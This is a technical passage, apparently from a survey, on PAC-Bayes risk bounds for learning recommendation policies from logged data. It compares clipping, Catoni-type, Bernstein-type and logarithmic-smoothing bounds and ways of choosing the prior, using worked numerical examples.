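Suppose the service has only two films. The logging policy shows the thriller with probability 0.2 and the comedy with probability 0.8. Visitors finish the thriller half the time and the comedy a quarter of the time, so the logging policy's risk is −0.30. A new policy that swaps the two probabilities would have a risk of −0.45, but the average cost in the log is −0.30 regardless of the new policy.

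Importance weighting multiplies each logged cost by the new policy's probability of the logged action divided by the logging policy's:

$$\hat R_n(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{\pi(a_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_0(a_i\mid x_i)}\,c_i.$$

In 10,000 visits, about 2,000 visitors saw the thriller and 1,000 finished it. Each finish counts 0.8/0.2 = 4 times. Another 2,000 visitors finished the comedy, and each of those finishes counts a quarter. The weighted total is 4,500, so the estimate is −0.45. This works because the logging policy picks action $a$ with probability $\pi_0(a\mid x)$, which cancels the weight's denominator and leaves the average cost under $\pi$. The only requirement is that $\pi_0$ gives some probability to every action that $\pi$ might choose.

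The estimate is right on average but noisy. In this example the weighted loss of a single visit has a variance of 1.41, against 0.25 if the new policy had served the visitor. The 10,000 logged visits therefore give about as precise an estimate of the new policy's risk as 1,750 live visits would. The noise is much worse for rare actions. If the logging policy shows a film once in a thousand visits and the new policy always shows it, one finished viewing is weighted by 1,000 and lowers the estimate by 0.1.

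This affects PAC-Bayes bounds more than ordinary confidence intervals, because PAC-Bayes proofs work with deterministic rules. A rule's weight is $1/\pi_0(a_i\mid x_i)$ if it would have chosen the logged action and 0 otherwise. If the logging policy picks uniformly among ten films, its own weights are all 1, but the deterministic rules it mixes have weights of 0 and 10.

### Clipping errs on the safe side

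Clipping limits the weights by putting a floor $\tau$ under the logging probability:

$$\hat R_n^\tau(\pi) = \frac1n\sum_i c_i\,\frac{\pi(a_i\mid x_i)}{\max\{\tau,\,\pi_0(a_i\mid x_i)\}}.$$

With $\tau = 0.1$, no weight exceeds 10. A film that the logging policy shows 2% of the time gets a weight of 10 instead of 50, so on average the estimate includes only a fifth of that film's success under the new policy.

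Clipping biases the risk estimate upwards. Every cost is at most 0, so a smaller weight moves each term towards 0, and the clipped estimate is on average no lower than the true risk. An upper bound on that average is therefore also an upper bound on the risk, with no separate term needed for the bias. With positive losses, clipping would lower the estimate and the argument would fail. Flynn and colleagues prove the corresponding result for rewards, where the clipped estimate is too low on average and a lower bound remains valid.

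Many authors clip the whole weight, replacing it by $1/\tau$ when it is larger. Sakhi et al. (2023) instead clip the logging probability, raising it to $\tau$ when it is smaller, because this makes the estimate linear in the policy. The estimate for $\pi_Q$ is then the average of the estimates for rules drawn from $Q$, as the PAC-Bayes proof requires. The two methods give the same estimate for a deterministic rule, but clipping the probability can add bias for a randomised policy. For example, if the policy gives probability 0.5 to an action that the logging policy took with probability 0.05, the true weight is 10. With $\tau = 0.1$, clipping the weight leaves it at 10, but clipping the probability reduces it to 5.

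### Two bounds on the same estimate

The bounds of the last section apply to losses between 0 and 1. A rule's clipped weighted costs lie between $-1/\tau$ and 0, so we multiply them by $\tau$ and add 1. The average loss is then $1 + \tau\hat R_n^\tau(\pi_Q)$. To convert the resulting bound back to the cost scale, we subtract 1 and divide by $\tau$, which multiplies the penalty by $1/\tau$.

Write $\kappa = [\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) + \ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)]/n$ for the right side of the PAC-Bayes-kl bound. London and Sandler used McAllester's 2003 relaxation, and in the slightly tighter version that Sakhi and colleagues state, it gives

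$$R(\pi_Q) \le \hat R_n^\tau(\pi_Q) + \sqrt{\frac{2\left[\hat R_n^\tau(\pi_Q) + 1/\tau\right]\kappa}{\tau}} + \frac{2\kappa}{\tau}.$$

Sakhi and colleagues use the Catoni bound instead, with the larger logarithm that lets the service choose $\beta$ after seeing the data:

$$R(\pi_Q) \le \min_{\beta>0}\; \frac{1 - \exp\left(-\tau\beta\,\hat R_n^\tau(\pi_Q) - \kappa\right)}{\tau\,(e^\beta - 1)}.$$

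Since this minimum is the inverted kl bound again, it is never higher than the McAllester form.

The gap can determine whether a guarantee is usable. Suppose there are 10 actions, one of which is right for each context, and the logging policy chooses uniformly. Every logging probability is then 0.1, and the logging policy's risk is −0.10. Let $\tau = 0.1$, $n = 50{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.05$, and suppose a learned policy has an estimated cost of −0.6 and a divergence of 500 nats. Then $\kappa = 509.1/50{,}000 = 0.01018$, and the average scaled loss is $1 - 0.06 = 0.94$.

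For the McAllester form, the penalty on the loss scale is $\sqrt{2 \times 0.94 \times 0.01018} + 2 \times 0.01018 = 0.1587$. Dividing by $\tau$ gives 1.587, and the bound is **+0.99**, which is vacuous. The Catoni bound is smallest at $\beta = 0.66$, where the exponent is $0.0396 - 0.0102 = 0.0294$, the numerator is −0.0299 and the denominator is 0.0935. This gives a bound of **−0.32**, which guarantees that the policy improves on the logging policy by at least 0.22.

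The McAllester relaxation fails here because it is suited to losses near 0. A yes-or-no loss with mean $p$ has variance $p(1-p)$, which is close to $p$ when $p$ is small. The relaxation in effect uses $p$ as the variance. At a mean of 0.94 the variance is only 0.056, so the relaxation overstates it 17-fold and makes the penalty at least four times too wide. Even Pinsker's inequality, which treats every loss as having the maximum variance of 1/4, gives a better result, +0.11.

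A service also cannot realistically reach the region where the McAllester form is good. Sakhi and colleagues point out that the estimate would have to be near $-1/\tau$. This requires every logged cost to be −1 and every logged action to have had a probability of at most $\tau$. A logging policy that is always right would normally choose its actions with probability near 1, so $\tau$ would have to be near 1 too.

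A relaxation made for losses near 1 is the mirror image of McAllester's. For $p > q$, $\mathrm{kl}(q,p) \ge (p-q)^2/(2(1-q))$, and this leads to

$$R(\pi_Q) \le \hat R_n^\tau(\pi_Q) + \sqrt{\frac{2\,|\hat R_n^\tau(\pi_Q)|\,\kappa}{\tau}}.$$

In the example it gives −0.25, a little worse than exact inversion but already far below the logging policy's risk.

### How fast the penalty shrinks

Sakhi and colleagues describe the Catoni penalty as being of order $\mathrm{KL}/(\tau n)$, which would be a better rate in $n$ than the McAllester form's $\frac1\tau\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/n}$. Their appendix obtains it by using $1 - e^{-x} \le x$ and fixing $\beta$ at 1/50. The bound is then at most

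$$\frac{\beta}{e^\beta-1}\,\hat R_n^\tau(\pi_Q) + \frac{\kappa}{\tau(e^\beta-1)}.$$

At $\beta = 1/50$ the factor on the estimate is 0.990, which they round to 1, and the factor on $\kappa/\tau$ is about 50. In the ten-action example the result is +4.45. The rounding omits 1% of the estimate, which stays in the penalty at this $\beta$ however large $n$ becomes. Removing it requires $\beta$ to shrink as $n$ grows, but then the factor $1/(e^\beta-1)$ grows without limit. Choosing $\beta$ to best balance these two effects gives $\sqrt{2|\hat R_n^\tau|\kappa/\tau}$, the same expression as the mirror-image relaxation.

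A direct calculation also gives a rate close to $1/\sqrt n$. If the log grows from 50,000 visits to 200,000 and nothing else changes, the Catoni penalty falls from 0.28 to 0.155. A $1/\sqrt n$ rate would cut it to 0.14, and a $1/n$ rate would cut it to 0.07.

The Catoni form therefore does better at small $\tau$, because its penalty grows like $1/\sqrt\tau$ as the clipping level falls, while the McAllester form's grows like $1/\tau$. The difference matters more as the number of actions rises, because under uniform logging over $K$ actions the estimate stays unbiased only if $\tau$ is at most $1/K$. With 100 actions, $\tau = 0.01$ and the other numbers as before, the McAllester form gives +15.7 and the Catoni form −0.044. The logging policy's risk is now −0.01, so even the weak Catoni guarantee shows an improvement. Flynn and colleagues find the same $1/\sqrt{\tau n}$ rate for a Bernstein-type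 bound. They also show that when $\tau n$ is small compared with the divergence, the guarantee from the inverted kl bound decays roughly exponentially towards zero without crossing it.

### A control variate and a Bernstein-type bound

Clipping with a single $\tau$ treats every policy as if it relied on the rarest actions. A policy that mostly chooses what the logging policy also chose often has small weights and deserves a smaller penalty. The second bound of Sakhi and colleagues takes account of this, and it also reduces the noise by shifting the costs. For a constant $\xi$ between −1 and 0, their estimate is

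$$\hat R_n^{\tau,\xi}(\pi) = \xi + \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{\pi(a_i\mid x_i)}{\max\{\pi_0(a_i\mid x_i),\tau\}}\,(c_i-\xi).$$

Without clipping, the weights have expectation 1, so adding $\xi$ back leaves the estimate unbiased. With $\xi = -1/2$, a finished film counts as −1/2 and an abandoned one as +1/2, and the largest squared value falls from 1 to 1/4. The constant is a simple control variate, a quantity with a known average that is subtracted to reduce noise. When all costs are negative, a policy can lower its estimate just by agreeing with many logged actions, good or bad. The shift weakens this effect because agreeing with a bad action now raises the estimate.

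The shift has a cost. Some shifted costs are positive, so clipping no longer errs only on the safe side, and the bound has to include the bias. Define, for each policy, the share of its probability that clipping removes and the average second moment of its rules' weights:

$$B(\pi) = \frac1n\sum_i \sum_a \pi(a\mid x_i)\left(1-\tfrac{\pi_0(a\mid x_i)}{\tau}\right)_{\!+}, \qquad V(\pi) = \frac1n\sum_i\sum_a \frac{\pi(a\mid x_i)\,\pi_0(a\mid x_i)}{\max\{\pi_0(a\mid x_i),\tau\}^2},$$

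where the plus sign means that negative values count as zero. Let $\Lambda$ be a finite set of candidate values for $\lambda$, fixed in advance. With probability at least $1-\delta$, for all $Q$ at once,

$$R(\pi_Q) \le \hat R_n^{\tau,\xi} - \xi B + \sqrt{\tfrac{\mathrm{KL} + \ln(4\sqrt n/\delta)}{2n}} + \min_{\lambda\in\Lambda}\left\{\tfrac{\mathrm{KL}+\ln(2|\Lambda|/\delta)}{\lambda n} + \lambda\,\ell_\xi\, g(\lambda b_\xi)\,V\right\},$$

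with $g(u) = (e^u-1-u)/u^2$, $\ell_\xi = \max\{\xi^2,(1+\xi)^2\}$ and $b_\xi = (1+\xi)/\tau - \xi$. For small $\lambda$, $g$ is close to 1/2, and the last term is roughly $\sqrt{2\,\ell_\xi V\,\mathrm{KL}/n}$.

Each term bounds one of three parts of the error. The square root covers the gap between the logged contexts and the whole population, and has no factor of $1/\tau$ because this gap does not involve the weights. The term $-\xi B$ covers the clipping bias, and the term in braces covers the randomness in which actions the logging policy drew in those contexts. Because the proof conditions on the contexts, a version of it still holds when the log contains several different actions for the same context, even though such repeats break the independence that Catoni's bound needs.

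$V$ is at most $1/\tau$ and reaches that value when logging is uniform and $\tau = 1/K$, so uniform logging is the worst case for this bound. When logging was close to uniform, the Bernstein-type bound with $\xi=0$ was worse than the Catoni form on all four datasets described earlier, and the version with $\xi=-1/2$ was worse on one. When logging was more peaked, $\xi=-1/2$ gave the best guarantees on all four. The practical drawback is that $B$ and $V$ require the logging policy's probability for every action in every logged context, whereas the Catoni form requires only the probability of the action the service took.

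### Gentler ways to shrink a weight

Clipping caps weights at a threshold, while three other methods shrink them gradually. Exponential smoothing divides by $\pi_0^\alpha$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Implicit exploration, which Germano Gabbianelli, Gergely Neu and Matteo Papini introduced to learning from logs, divides by $\pi_0 + \gamma$, as if the logging policy had explored slightly more. Logarithmic smoothing, which Sakhi and colleagues proposed in 2024, takes a logarithm of the weighted cost. The table shows what each does to a deterministic rule's weight on a cost of −1.

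| Logging probability | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain importance weight | 1.11 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Clipping, $\tau=0.1$ | 1.11 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Exponential smoothing, $\alpha=0.8$ | 1.09 | 6.3 | 40 | 251 |
| Implicit exploration, $\gamma=0.05$ | 1.05 | 6.7 | 16.7 | 19.6 |
| Logarithmic smoothing, $\lambda=0.1$ | 1.05 | 6.9 | 24 | 46 |

Implicit exploration never gives a weight above $1/\gamma$, here 20. Logarithmic smoothing does not bound the weights, but they grow slowly enough that the estimate's variance is at most $1/(\lambda n)$. All four methods only reduce weights, so when costs are at most 0, their bias can only overestimate a policy's cost.

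### Why the logarithm is the natural choice

The logarithmic smoothing bound follows from the five steps of the last section, with an unusually clean first step. Fix a rule $d$ and a number $\lambda>0$, which here is on a per-visit scale. For visit $i$, let $z_i$ be $\lambda|c_i|/\pi_0(a_i\mid x_i)$ if the rule agrees with the logged action and 0 otherwise. Importance weighting is unbiased, so the average of $z_i$ is $\lambda|R(d)|$. The visits are independent, so

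$$\mathbb{E}_S\left[\exp\Big(\sum_i \ln(1+z_i)\Big)\right] = \mathbb{E}_S\left[\prod_i (1+z_i)\right] = \big(1+\lambda|R(d)|\big)^n.$$

This is an equality. The Hoeffding and Catoni proofs have an inequality at this point, and both need a ceiling on the weights to get it. The remaining steps are the same as before and give, with probability at least $1-\delta$, for all $Q$ at once,

$$R(\pi_Q) \le \frac1\lambda\left[1-\exp\left(-\lambda\hat R_n^{\lambda}(\pi_Q) - \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}\right)\right],$$

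$$\hat R_n^{\lambda}(\pi) = -\frac{1}{\lambda n}\sum_{i=1}^n \pi(a_i\mid x_i)\,\ln\left(1+\frac{\lambda|c_i|}{\pi_0(a_i\mid x_i)}\right).$$

Sakhi and colleagues call this the linearised version. Their original estimator puts the whole weight $\pi/\pi_0$ inside the logarithm, which works for evaluating one fixed policy but is not linear in $\pi$. The two estimators agree for deterministic rules, and averaging extends the linearised one to mixtures of those rules.

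If a function $f$ satisfies $f(z) \le \ln(1+z)$ for every $z\ge0$, replacing the logarithm with $f$ keeps the proof valid but can only loosen the bound. Implicit exploration with $\gamma=\lambda/2$ corresponds to such a function, because its $f(z)$ is at most $z/(1+z/2)$, which is at most $\ln(1+z)$. For fixed policies, Sakhi and colleagues prove that the logarithmic smoothing bound is never above the implicit exploration bound with the same $\lambda$.

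Sakhi and colleagues derive clipping as the best regulariser for a bound that uses only the first two moments of the weighted costs. Such a bound replaces $\ln(1+z)$ with $z - z^2/2$, which rises until $z=1$ and then falls, so the best choice is to hold $z$ at 1 once it gets there. This means clipping the weighted cost at $1/\lambda$. They note that one should clip the product of weight and cost, and that clipping the weight alone is equivalent only when costs are 0 or −1. When the bound includes every moment, the best choice is not to clip.

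Catoni's bound on the clipped estimate has the same structure, with $\lambda = \tau(e^\beta-1)$. For costs of 0 or −1, its function rises linearly in $1/\pi_0$ from 0 to $\beta$, which it reaches at $\pi_0=\tau$, and then stays flat. The logarithm is concave, passes through both ends of this line and keeps rising beyond it. So if $\beta$ and $\lambda$ are both fixed in advance and matched in this way, the logarithmic smoothing bound is at least as tight. Under uniform logging with $\tau=1/K$, every logging probability is $\tau$ and the two bounds coincide. This argument does not cover exponential smoothing, because its weights exceed the logarithm when $\pi_0$ is very small.

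The domination holds for a given $\lambda$, but not if $\lambda$ is badly chosen. In the ten-action example, $\lambda = 0.09$ gives −0.32. Sakhi and colleagues use $\lambda = 2/\sqrt n$ to show that the learned policy approaches the best one at a $1/\sqrt n$ rate, but in this example that $\lambda$ is 0.009 and gives +0.55.

### A two-sided bound for any weighting

Each method so far came with its own bound, so a comparison of learned policies could not separate the weighting from the bound. Aouali, Brunel and colleagues (2024), in *Unified PAC-Bayesian Study of Pessimism for Offline Policy Learning*, prove one bound that covers clipping, exponential smoothing, implicit exploration and harmonic weights (a further smoothing that is not linear in the policy). When the regularised weight is linear in the policy, it reads

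$$\left|R(\pi_Q)-\hat R_n(\pi_Q)\right| \le \sqrt{\tfrac{\mathrm{KL}+\ln(4\sqrt n/\delta)}{2n}} + B(\pi_Q) + \tfrac{\mathrm{KL}+\ln(4/\delta)}{\lambda n} + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\bar V(\pi_Q).$$

Here $B$ is the average probability that the regularisation removes, and $\bar V$ is the sum of the second moment of the weights under the logging policy and the second moment of the weighted costs in the log.

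The bound limits the estimate's error in both directions. Aouali and colleagues argue that an upper bound alone does not show that an estimate is any good, because an estimate of 0 for every policy is always a valid upper limit on the risk but is useless for choosing between policies. With a two-sided bound whose width $f$ depends on the policy, the policy that minimises the estimate plus $f$ has a risk that exceeds the best policy's by at most twice the value of $f$ at the best policy. The estimate therefore only has to be accurate for good policies. However, the bound includes a penalty for bias even when the bias makes the estimate too high, and Aouali and colleagues acknowledge that treating both directions alike may make the bound loose. The 2024 paper by Sakhi and colleagues also limits the gap to the best policy, but it bounds each side separately.

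### The bounds side by side

The next table gives the formulas' values in two cases, both with 10 actions, 50,000 visits, 500 nats, $\tau=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$. The uniform case is the one above. In the peaked case, the logging policy gives probability 0.9 to one action in each context and splits the rest evenly, and the new policy always takes the favoured action, with an estimated cost of −0.80. The Bernstein-type bound uses a grid of 100 values of $\lambda$. The last three bounds fix $\lambda$ at 0.036, 0.08 and 0.09 respectively, near its best value for each in the uniform case.

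| Bound | Uniform logging, estimate −0.60 | Peaked logging, estimate −0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| McAllester form | +0.99 | +0.77 |
| Pinsker form | +0.11 | −0.09 |
| Catoni form, minimised over $\beta$ | −0.32 | −0.47 |
| Bernstein-type, $\xi=0$ | −0.04 | −0.55 |
| Bernstein-type, $\xi=-1/2$ | −0.29 | −0.64 |
| Two-sided bound | +0.04 | −0.41 |
| Implicit exploration | −0.30 | −0.64 |
| Logarithmic smoothing, linearised | −0.32 | −0.67 |

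The Catoni form is as tight as any of the others under uniform logging but looser under peaked logging, because it still allows for importance weights of 10 when the new policy's weights are 1.11. Implicit exploration and logarithmic smoothing use the logged probabilities directly, so they adapt automatically.

None of these values would justify deployment in the peaked case, because the logging policy already has a risk of about −0.72. But a policy this close to the logging policy would normally have a divergence much smaller than 500 nats. At 50 nats, logarithmic smoothing gives −0.78 and the Bernstein-type bound with $\xi=-1/2$ gives −0.75, either of which would justify deployment, while the Catoni form gives −0.67, which would not.

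### Measured tightness

Sakhi and colleagues tested the 2024 bounds on real data for fixed policies, so these results involve no divergence term. In one experiment, they turned kropt, a dataset of chess endgame positions, into a decision problem with noisy rewards. They collected data with a faulty logging policy and used the bounds to evaluate a nearly ideal one. They reported the relative radius, which is the distance between the bound and the true risk as a fraction of the true risk. If the true risk is −0.80, a radius of 0.362 means a bound of −0.51.

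| Logged visits | Self-normalised weights, Efron–Stein bound | Clipping, empirical Bernstein bound | Implicit exploration | Clipping, two-moment bound | Logarithmic smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 1.000 | 0.917 | 0.373 | 0.364 | 0.362 |
| 1,024 | 0.794 | 0.554 | 0.226 | 0.240 | 0.213 |
| 4,096 | 0.472 | 0.327 | 0.126 | 0.147 | 0.117 |
| 16,384 | 0.257 | 0.138 | 0.041 | 0.049 | 0.035 |

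Logarithmic smoothing was tightest at every sample size, but its lead over implicit exploration was small, 0.035 against 0.041 at the largest sample size. The older bounds were much wider. At 16,384 visits the empirical Bernstein bound was about four times as wide, and the bound for self-normalised weights, which divide by their own sum, was about seven times as wide. Across roughly 500 combinations of 11 datasets, noise levels and policies, logarithmic smoothing was again tightest, with implicit exploration and two-moment clipping close to each other. The same paper also minimised PAC-Bayes bounds over policies, and reports that the linearised version of logarithmic smoothing gave the strongest guarantees of the five methods compared.

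In 2022, Flynn and colleagues compared the earlier PAC-Bayes bounds, optimising each over $Q$ before evaluating it. They used simulated problems with 1,000 logged decisions and no context, or 10,000 decisions with contexts, and varied the number of actions from 2 to 50. The inverted kl bound, which is the Catoni form minimised over $\beta$, gave the best guarantee throughout, and the policies learned from it also earned the most reward. Every bound weakened quickly as the number of actions grew, and the Pinsker and Hoeffding types weakened fastest. Increasing the number of context features from 2 to 50 had much less effect.

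In the survey's experiments, clipping made no difference with uniform logging. With an informative logging policy, which favoured the better actions but gave every action at least a 1% chance, the unclipped bound was worse than with uniform logging, even though the data came from a better policy. This is probably because the rarest actions had weights of up to 100 instead of 10, and the unclipped bound has to allow for the largest possible weight. Clipping could improve both the guarantee and the learned policy in such cases. The survey predates the use of implicit exploration and logarithmic smoothing in this setting, so it ranks only the older bounds.

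### Later estimators

There is still no PAC-Bayes guarantee of this kind for self-normalised weights. Flynn and colleagues know of no computable bound on their bias without further assumptions about the rewards, and the unified bound of Aouali and colleagues excludes them because each weight depends on all the others.

The *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2025) replaces the average of the weighted rewards with the logarithm of an average of exponentials, which damps extreme values across the whole logged dataset. Its appendix only sketches the derivation of PAC-Bayes bounds for a distribution over policies, and one side of the result holds only when the sample is large enough. *Refined PAC-Bayes Bounds for Offline Bandits* (2025) keeps plain importance weighting and refines the bound. *Sequential Off-Policy Learning with Logarithmic Smoothing* (2025)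 extends the logarithmic smoothing estimator to logged data collected by a changing policy.

All of these estimators still divide by logging probabilities, which limits them when there are very many actions. Sakhi and colleagues expect logarithmic smoothing to do poorly in extremely large action spaces unless the service adds some structure. One option is to compute the weights on a description of the film, such as its genre and length, because a new policy may rarely show the same film as the old one but often show the same kind. The estimate stays unbiased only if the description captures everything about the film that affects the visitor's reaction. In a thesis defended in March 2026, Aouali argues that with large catalogues the difficulty of optimising such objectives matters more than the accuracy of the estimate, and reports tests with up to a million actions.

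## Choosing the prior

In most examples so far, the divergence between posterior and prior accounts for nearly all of the penalty. A service can reduce the divergence by learning less from the log or by starting from a prior close to the policy it will learn.

### Distance and width

The arithmetic is simplest for Gaussian distributions. Suppose each deterministic rule scores every film with a linear function of the visitor's features and shows the film with the highest score. With 100 features and ten films, a rule has 1,000 weights. Let the prior be a Gaussian centred at the weights $w_0$ with variance $\sigma_0^2$ in every direction, and let the posterior have centre $w$ and variance $\sigma^2$. For $D$ weights,

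$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) = \frac{\|w-w_0\|^2}{2\sigma_0^2} + \frac D2\left[\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma_0^2} - 1 - \ln\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma_0^2}\right].$$

If the two widths are equal, the bracket is zero, leaving the squared distance divided by twice the variance. Sakhi and colleagues use Gaussian priors with linear policies because the divergence then has a closed-form formula.

The service in the earlier example has data from 10,000 visits, including how each visitor would have reacted to every film, and runs a policy with risk −0.30. The new policy has an empirical risk of −0.40, a posterior variance of 1, and weights 84 units from the origin. The table shows the square-root bound under four priors.

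| Distance from prior's centre | Prior variance | KL divergence (nats) | Bound on risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84 | 1 | 3,528 | +0.02 (vacuous) |
| 84 | 8.06 | 1,043 | −0.171 |
| 10 | 1 | 50 | −0.346 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 48 | −0.347 |

The policy and the data are the same in every row, but the certificate is vacuous with a prior at the origin and tight enough to justify deployment with a prior 10 units from the learned weights. Widening a distant prior helps considerably, but not enough here. The best prior variance is $\sigma^2 + \|w-w_0\|^2/D$, which depends on the learned weights, so the service can't simply plug it in after training.

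### The logging policy as prior

A prior centred on the weights of the policy already in use is informative and takes no data away from the bound. If training changes those weights only a little, the KL penalty in the bound is small.

The logging policy can serve as the prior only if it does not depend on the sample used in the bound. A policy trained on last month's visits is a valid prior for this month's log. If the service retrained the policy every night on the growing log, the latest version depends on most of the sample and is not a valid prior.

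When the logging policy's parameters are unavailable, London and Sandler estimate them from the logged actions and penalise distance from the estimate. The estimate depends on the log, so they centre the formal prior on its expected value over all possible logs, which is fixed but unknown. If the fitting procedure is stable enough, the estimate lies within a distance of order $1/\sqrt n$ of that centre with high probability. Flynn and colleagues state the bound with this margin added to the measured distance before squaring.

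The divergence from this prior only roughly tracks how far the new policy departs from the old one, because it is measured over whole rules and can be much larger than the divergence in any one context. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of visitor and the prior picks between two films at random, independently for each kind. Moving from 50/50 to 80/20 gives a divergence of 0.19 nats for one kind of visitor and 193 nats for all of them.

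A logging policy that chooses films uniformly at random gives the smallest importance weights and so the best estimates, but as a prior it contains no information about which films are good. In the linear Gaussian model, this policy corresponds to a prior centred at the origin.

### Learning the prior from part of the log

The service can instead learn a prior from the log itself, provided that the bound doesn't count the visits it used. It trains a prior on the first $m$ visits, trains the posterior on all $n$, and computes the empirical risk on the remaining $n-m$ only. The PAC-Bayes-kl bound becomes

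$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat R_{\text{rest}}(\pi_Q),\,R(\pi_Q)\big) \le \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P_{1:m}) + \ln(2\sqrt{n-m}/\delta)}{n-m}.$$

Foong and colleagues call the two parts the prior set and the risk set. They stress that the posterior may depend on both, because the proof requires only that the prior be independent of the risk set.

Suppose the service trains a prior on 5,000 of its 10,000 visits, and the prior is centred 10 units from the final weights. The divergence is 50 nats, the bound divides by 5,000 instead of 10,000, and the certificate is −0.324. This is much better than the vacuous +0.02 from a prior centred at the origin, but worse than the −0.346 from an equally close prior chosen without using the log. If the logging policy is already within 50 nats of the final policy, the split helps only if the learned prior brings the divergence below about 21 nats. Choosing the best certificate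 from several split sizes also requires a union bound, which adds 1.6 nats for five sizes.

*On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds* (Dziugaite, Hsu and colleagues, 2020) proves that a prior conditioned on part of the sample can give a tighter bound than the data-free prior with the smallest expected divergence. For a given learning algorithm, that data-free prior is the average of the posteriors the algorithm would produce over all possible samples. No service can compute it, because that requires knowing the population. If the service sets visits aside at random, the data-dependent prior gives the tighter bound when the expected divergence per counted visit falls by more than the confidence term per counted visit rises.

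One example is a linear classifier trained on 100 examples whose inputs include 1,000 dimensions of pure noise. The algorithm passes through the data once with step size $1/t$ at step $t$, so the first example moves the weights 100 times as far as the last. Even the ideal data-free prior gives an expected bound on the error rate of at least 1.1, which is vacuous. A prior that also uses the first 24 examples gives about 0.15, computed from the other 76. Those 24 examples account for 98% of the variance that the sample causes in the final weights, so the final weights are easy to predict from them.

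The example is artificial, but neural networks trained by gradient descent behave somewhat similarly. On three combinations of network and image dataset, Dziugaite and colleagues centred a prior on the weights that the network reached using only a first fraction of the data, and the best certificate always came from a fraction above zero. Once the fraction reached 0.4, giving the prior extra fresh data brought it no closer to the final weights. When they trained networks on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, by minimising a bound directly, learning the prior from 70% of the data lowered the mean certificate from 0.303 to 0.031 and the test error from 0.116 to 0.022.

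### A finite family of priors

A service can fix a list of priors in advance and use the one that gives the tightest bound. A union bound over $M$ priors adds $\ln M$ nats, so a grid of 100 widths adds 4.6. In the table above, this would be small compared with the reduction in divergence from 3,528 nats to roughly 1,043. Choosing among the logging policy, last month's policy and a prior at the origin would add 1.1 nats.

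The service can split the failure probability unevenly across the priors. Giving prior $P_i$ a share $p_i$ adds $\ln(1/p_i)$ to the KL term in its bound, so the list of priors can be infinite if the shares sum to 1. Using the mixture $\sum_i p_iP_i$ as a single prior is at least as good, because it gives every rule at least $p_i$ times the probability that $P_i$ does.

This method combines well with the others because it loosens the bound so little, but it can only select from priors proposed before anyone saw the log.

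### Private priors

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect an algorithm's output. A randomised algorithm is $\eta$-differentially private if replacing one record changes the probability of any set of outputs by a factor of at most $e^\eta$. Dziugaite and Roy apply this to priors in *Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy* (2018). If a prior hardly depends on any single visit, it should behave almost as if it depended only on the population. The service may therefore use the whole log both to learn the prior and to compute the bound.

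In Flynn and colleagues' version, the penalty is $n\eta^2/2 + \eta\sqrt{n\ln(4/\delta)/2} + \ln 2$ nats. With 10,000 visits and $\delta = 0.05$, that is 2.7 nats at $\eta = 0.01$, 65 at $\eta = 0.1$ and more than 5,000 at $\eta = 1$. *Entropy-SGD optimizes the prior of a PAC-Bayes bound* (2017) uses a cruder form that adds about $2\eta^2$ to the right side of the kl bound, equivalent to 200 nats at $\eta = 0.1$.

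At $\eta = 0.1$, a prior can learn a useful amount without importance weights, but much less with them. One standard private method draws the prior's centre with a probability that falls by a factor of $e^{-\eta/2}$, about 0.95, for each additional error. A rule with 100 more errors in 10,000 is then 150 times less likely to be drawn. If a single visit can have an importance weight of 10, it can change a rule's total cost by 10, so the effect of each unit of cost has to be ten times smaller for the same privacy. The 100 extra errors would then make a rule only 1.6 times less likely to be drawn. The method also requires independent visits, and therefore one fixed logging policy.

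### Catoni's localisation

A prior may depend on the population, so it can favour rules with low true risk. One example is the Gibbs distribution with weights proportional to $P(d)\,e^{-\lambda' R(d)}$. Nobody can compute it because $R(d)$ is unknown, but Catoni used it in a proof whose result contains only an empirical version.

Let $P_R$ be this distribution and $P_{\hat R}$ the one with $\hat R_n(d)$ in place of $R(d)$, and let $Z_R$ and $Z_{\hat R}$ be the constants that make each sum to 1. From the definition of the divergence,

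$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P_R) = \mathrm{KL}(Q\|P_{\hat R}) + \lambda'\big(R(\pi_Q)-\hat R_n(\pi_Q)\big) + \ln\frac{Z_R}{Z_{\hat R}}.$$

The middle term contains the very gap that the bound is meant to limit, so we move it to the left side. There it reduces the factor on the gap from $\lambda$ to $\lambda-\lambda'$. The last term doesn't involve $Q$, and a second application of the same inequality limits it. For unclipped importance weights and a smallest logging probability of $\tau$, the bound in the survey by Flynn and colleagues becomes

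$$R(\pi_Q) \le \hat R_n(\pi_Q) + \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P_{\hat R}) + 2\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda-\lambda'} + \frac{(e-2)(\lambda^2+\lambda'^2)}{(\lambda-\lambda')\,n\tau}.$$

A posterior equal to $P_{\hat R}$ now has a divergence of zero, although it was trained on every visit. However, the localised bound has smaller denominators. If $\lambda'$ is half of $\lambda$, it beats the ordinary bound only when localising reduces the divergence to less than about a fifth of its ordinary value, which is realistic when $P$ is far from the posterior. For a Gibbs posterior that is roughly Gaussian, halving $\lambda$ doubles the variance and barely moves the centre, so the Gaussian formula gives a localised divergence of about 97 nats for 1,000 weights, however far the centre lies from $P$.

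The service needs $Z_{\hat R}$ to compute this divergence, and for a large set of rules $Z_{\hat R}$ is as hard to compute as the Gibbs posterior's $Z$.

### How these priors compared

Flynn and colleagues compared these approaches on their two kinds of simulated problem, both with ten actions and uniform logging. In the problem without context, one action had a success rate of 0.8, and the others had rates drawn at random between 0 and 0.8. The problem with contexts had ten features, and the right action succeeded 80% of the time and the others 20%.

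Without contexts, nothing beat a uniform prior. The divergence from a uniform prior over ten actions is at most $\ln 10 = 2.3$ nats, while the term $\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)$ is 7.1 for the 1,000 decisions. A perfect prior would reduce the numerator of the kl bound by at most a quarter, but learning the prior on half the data halves the denominator. The localised bound was best with $\lambda'=0$, which means no localisation.

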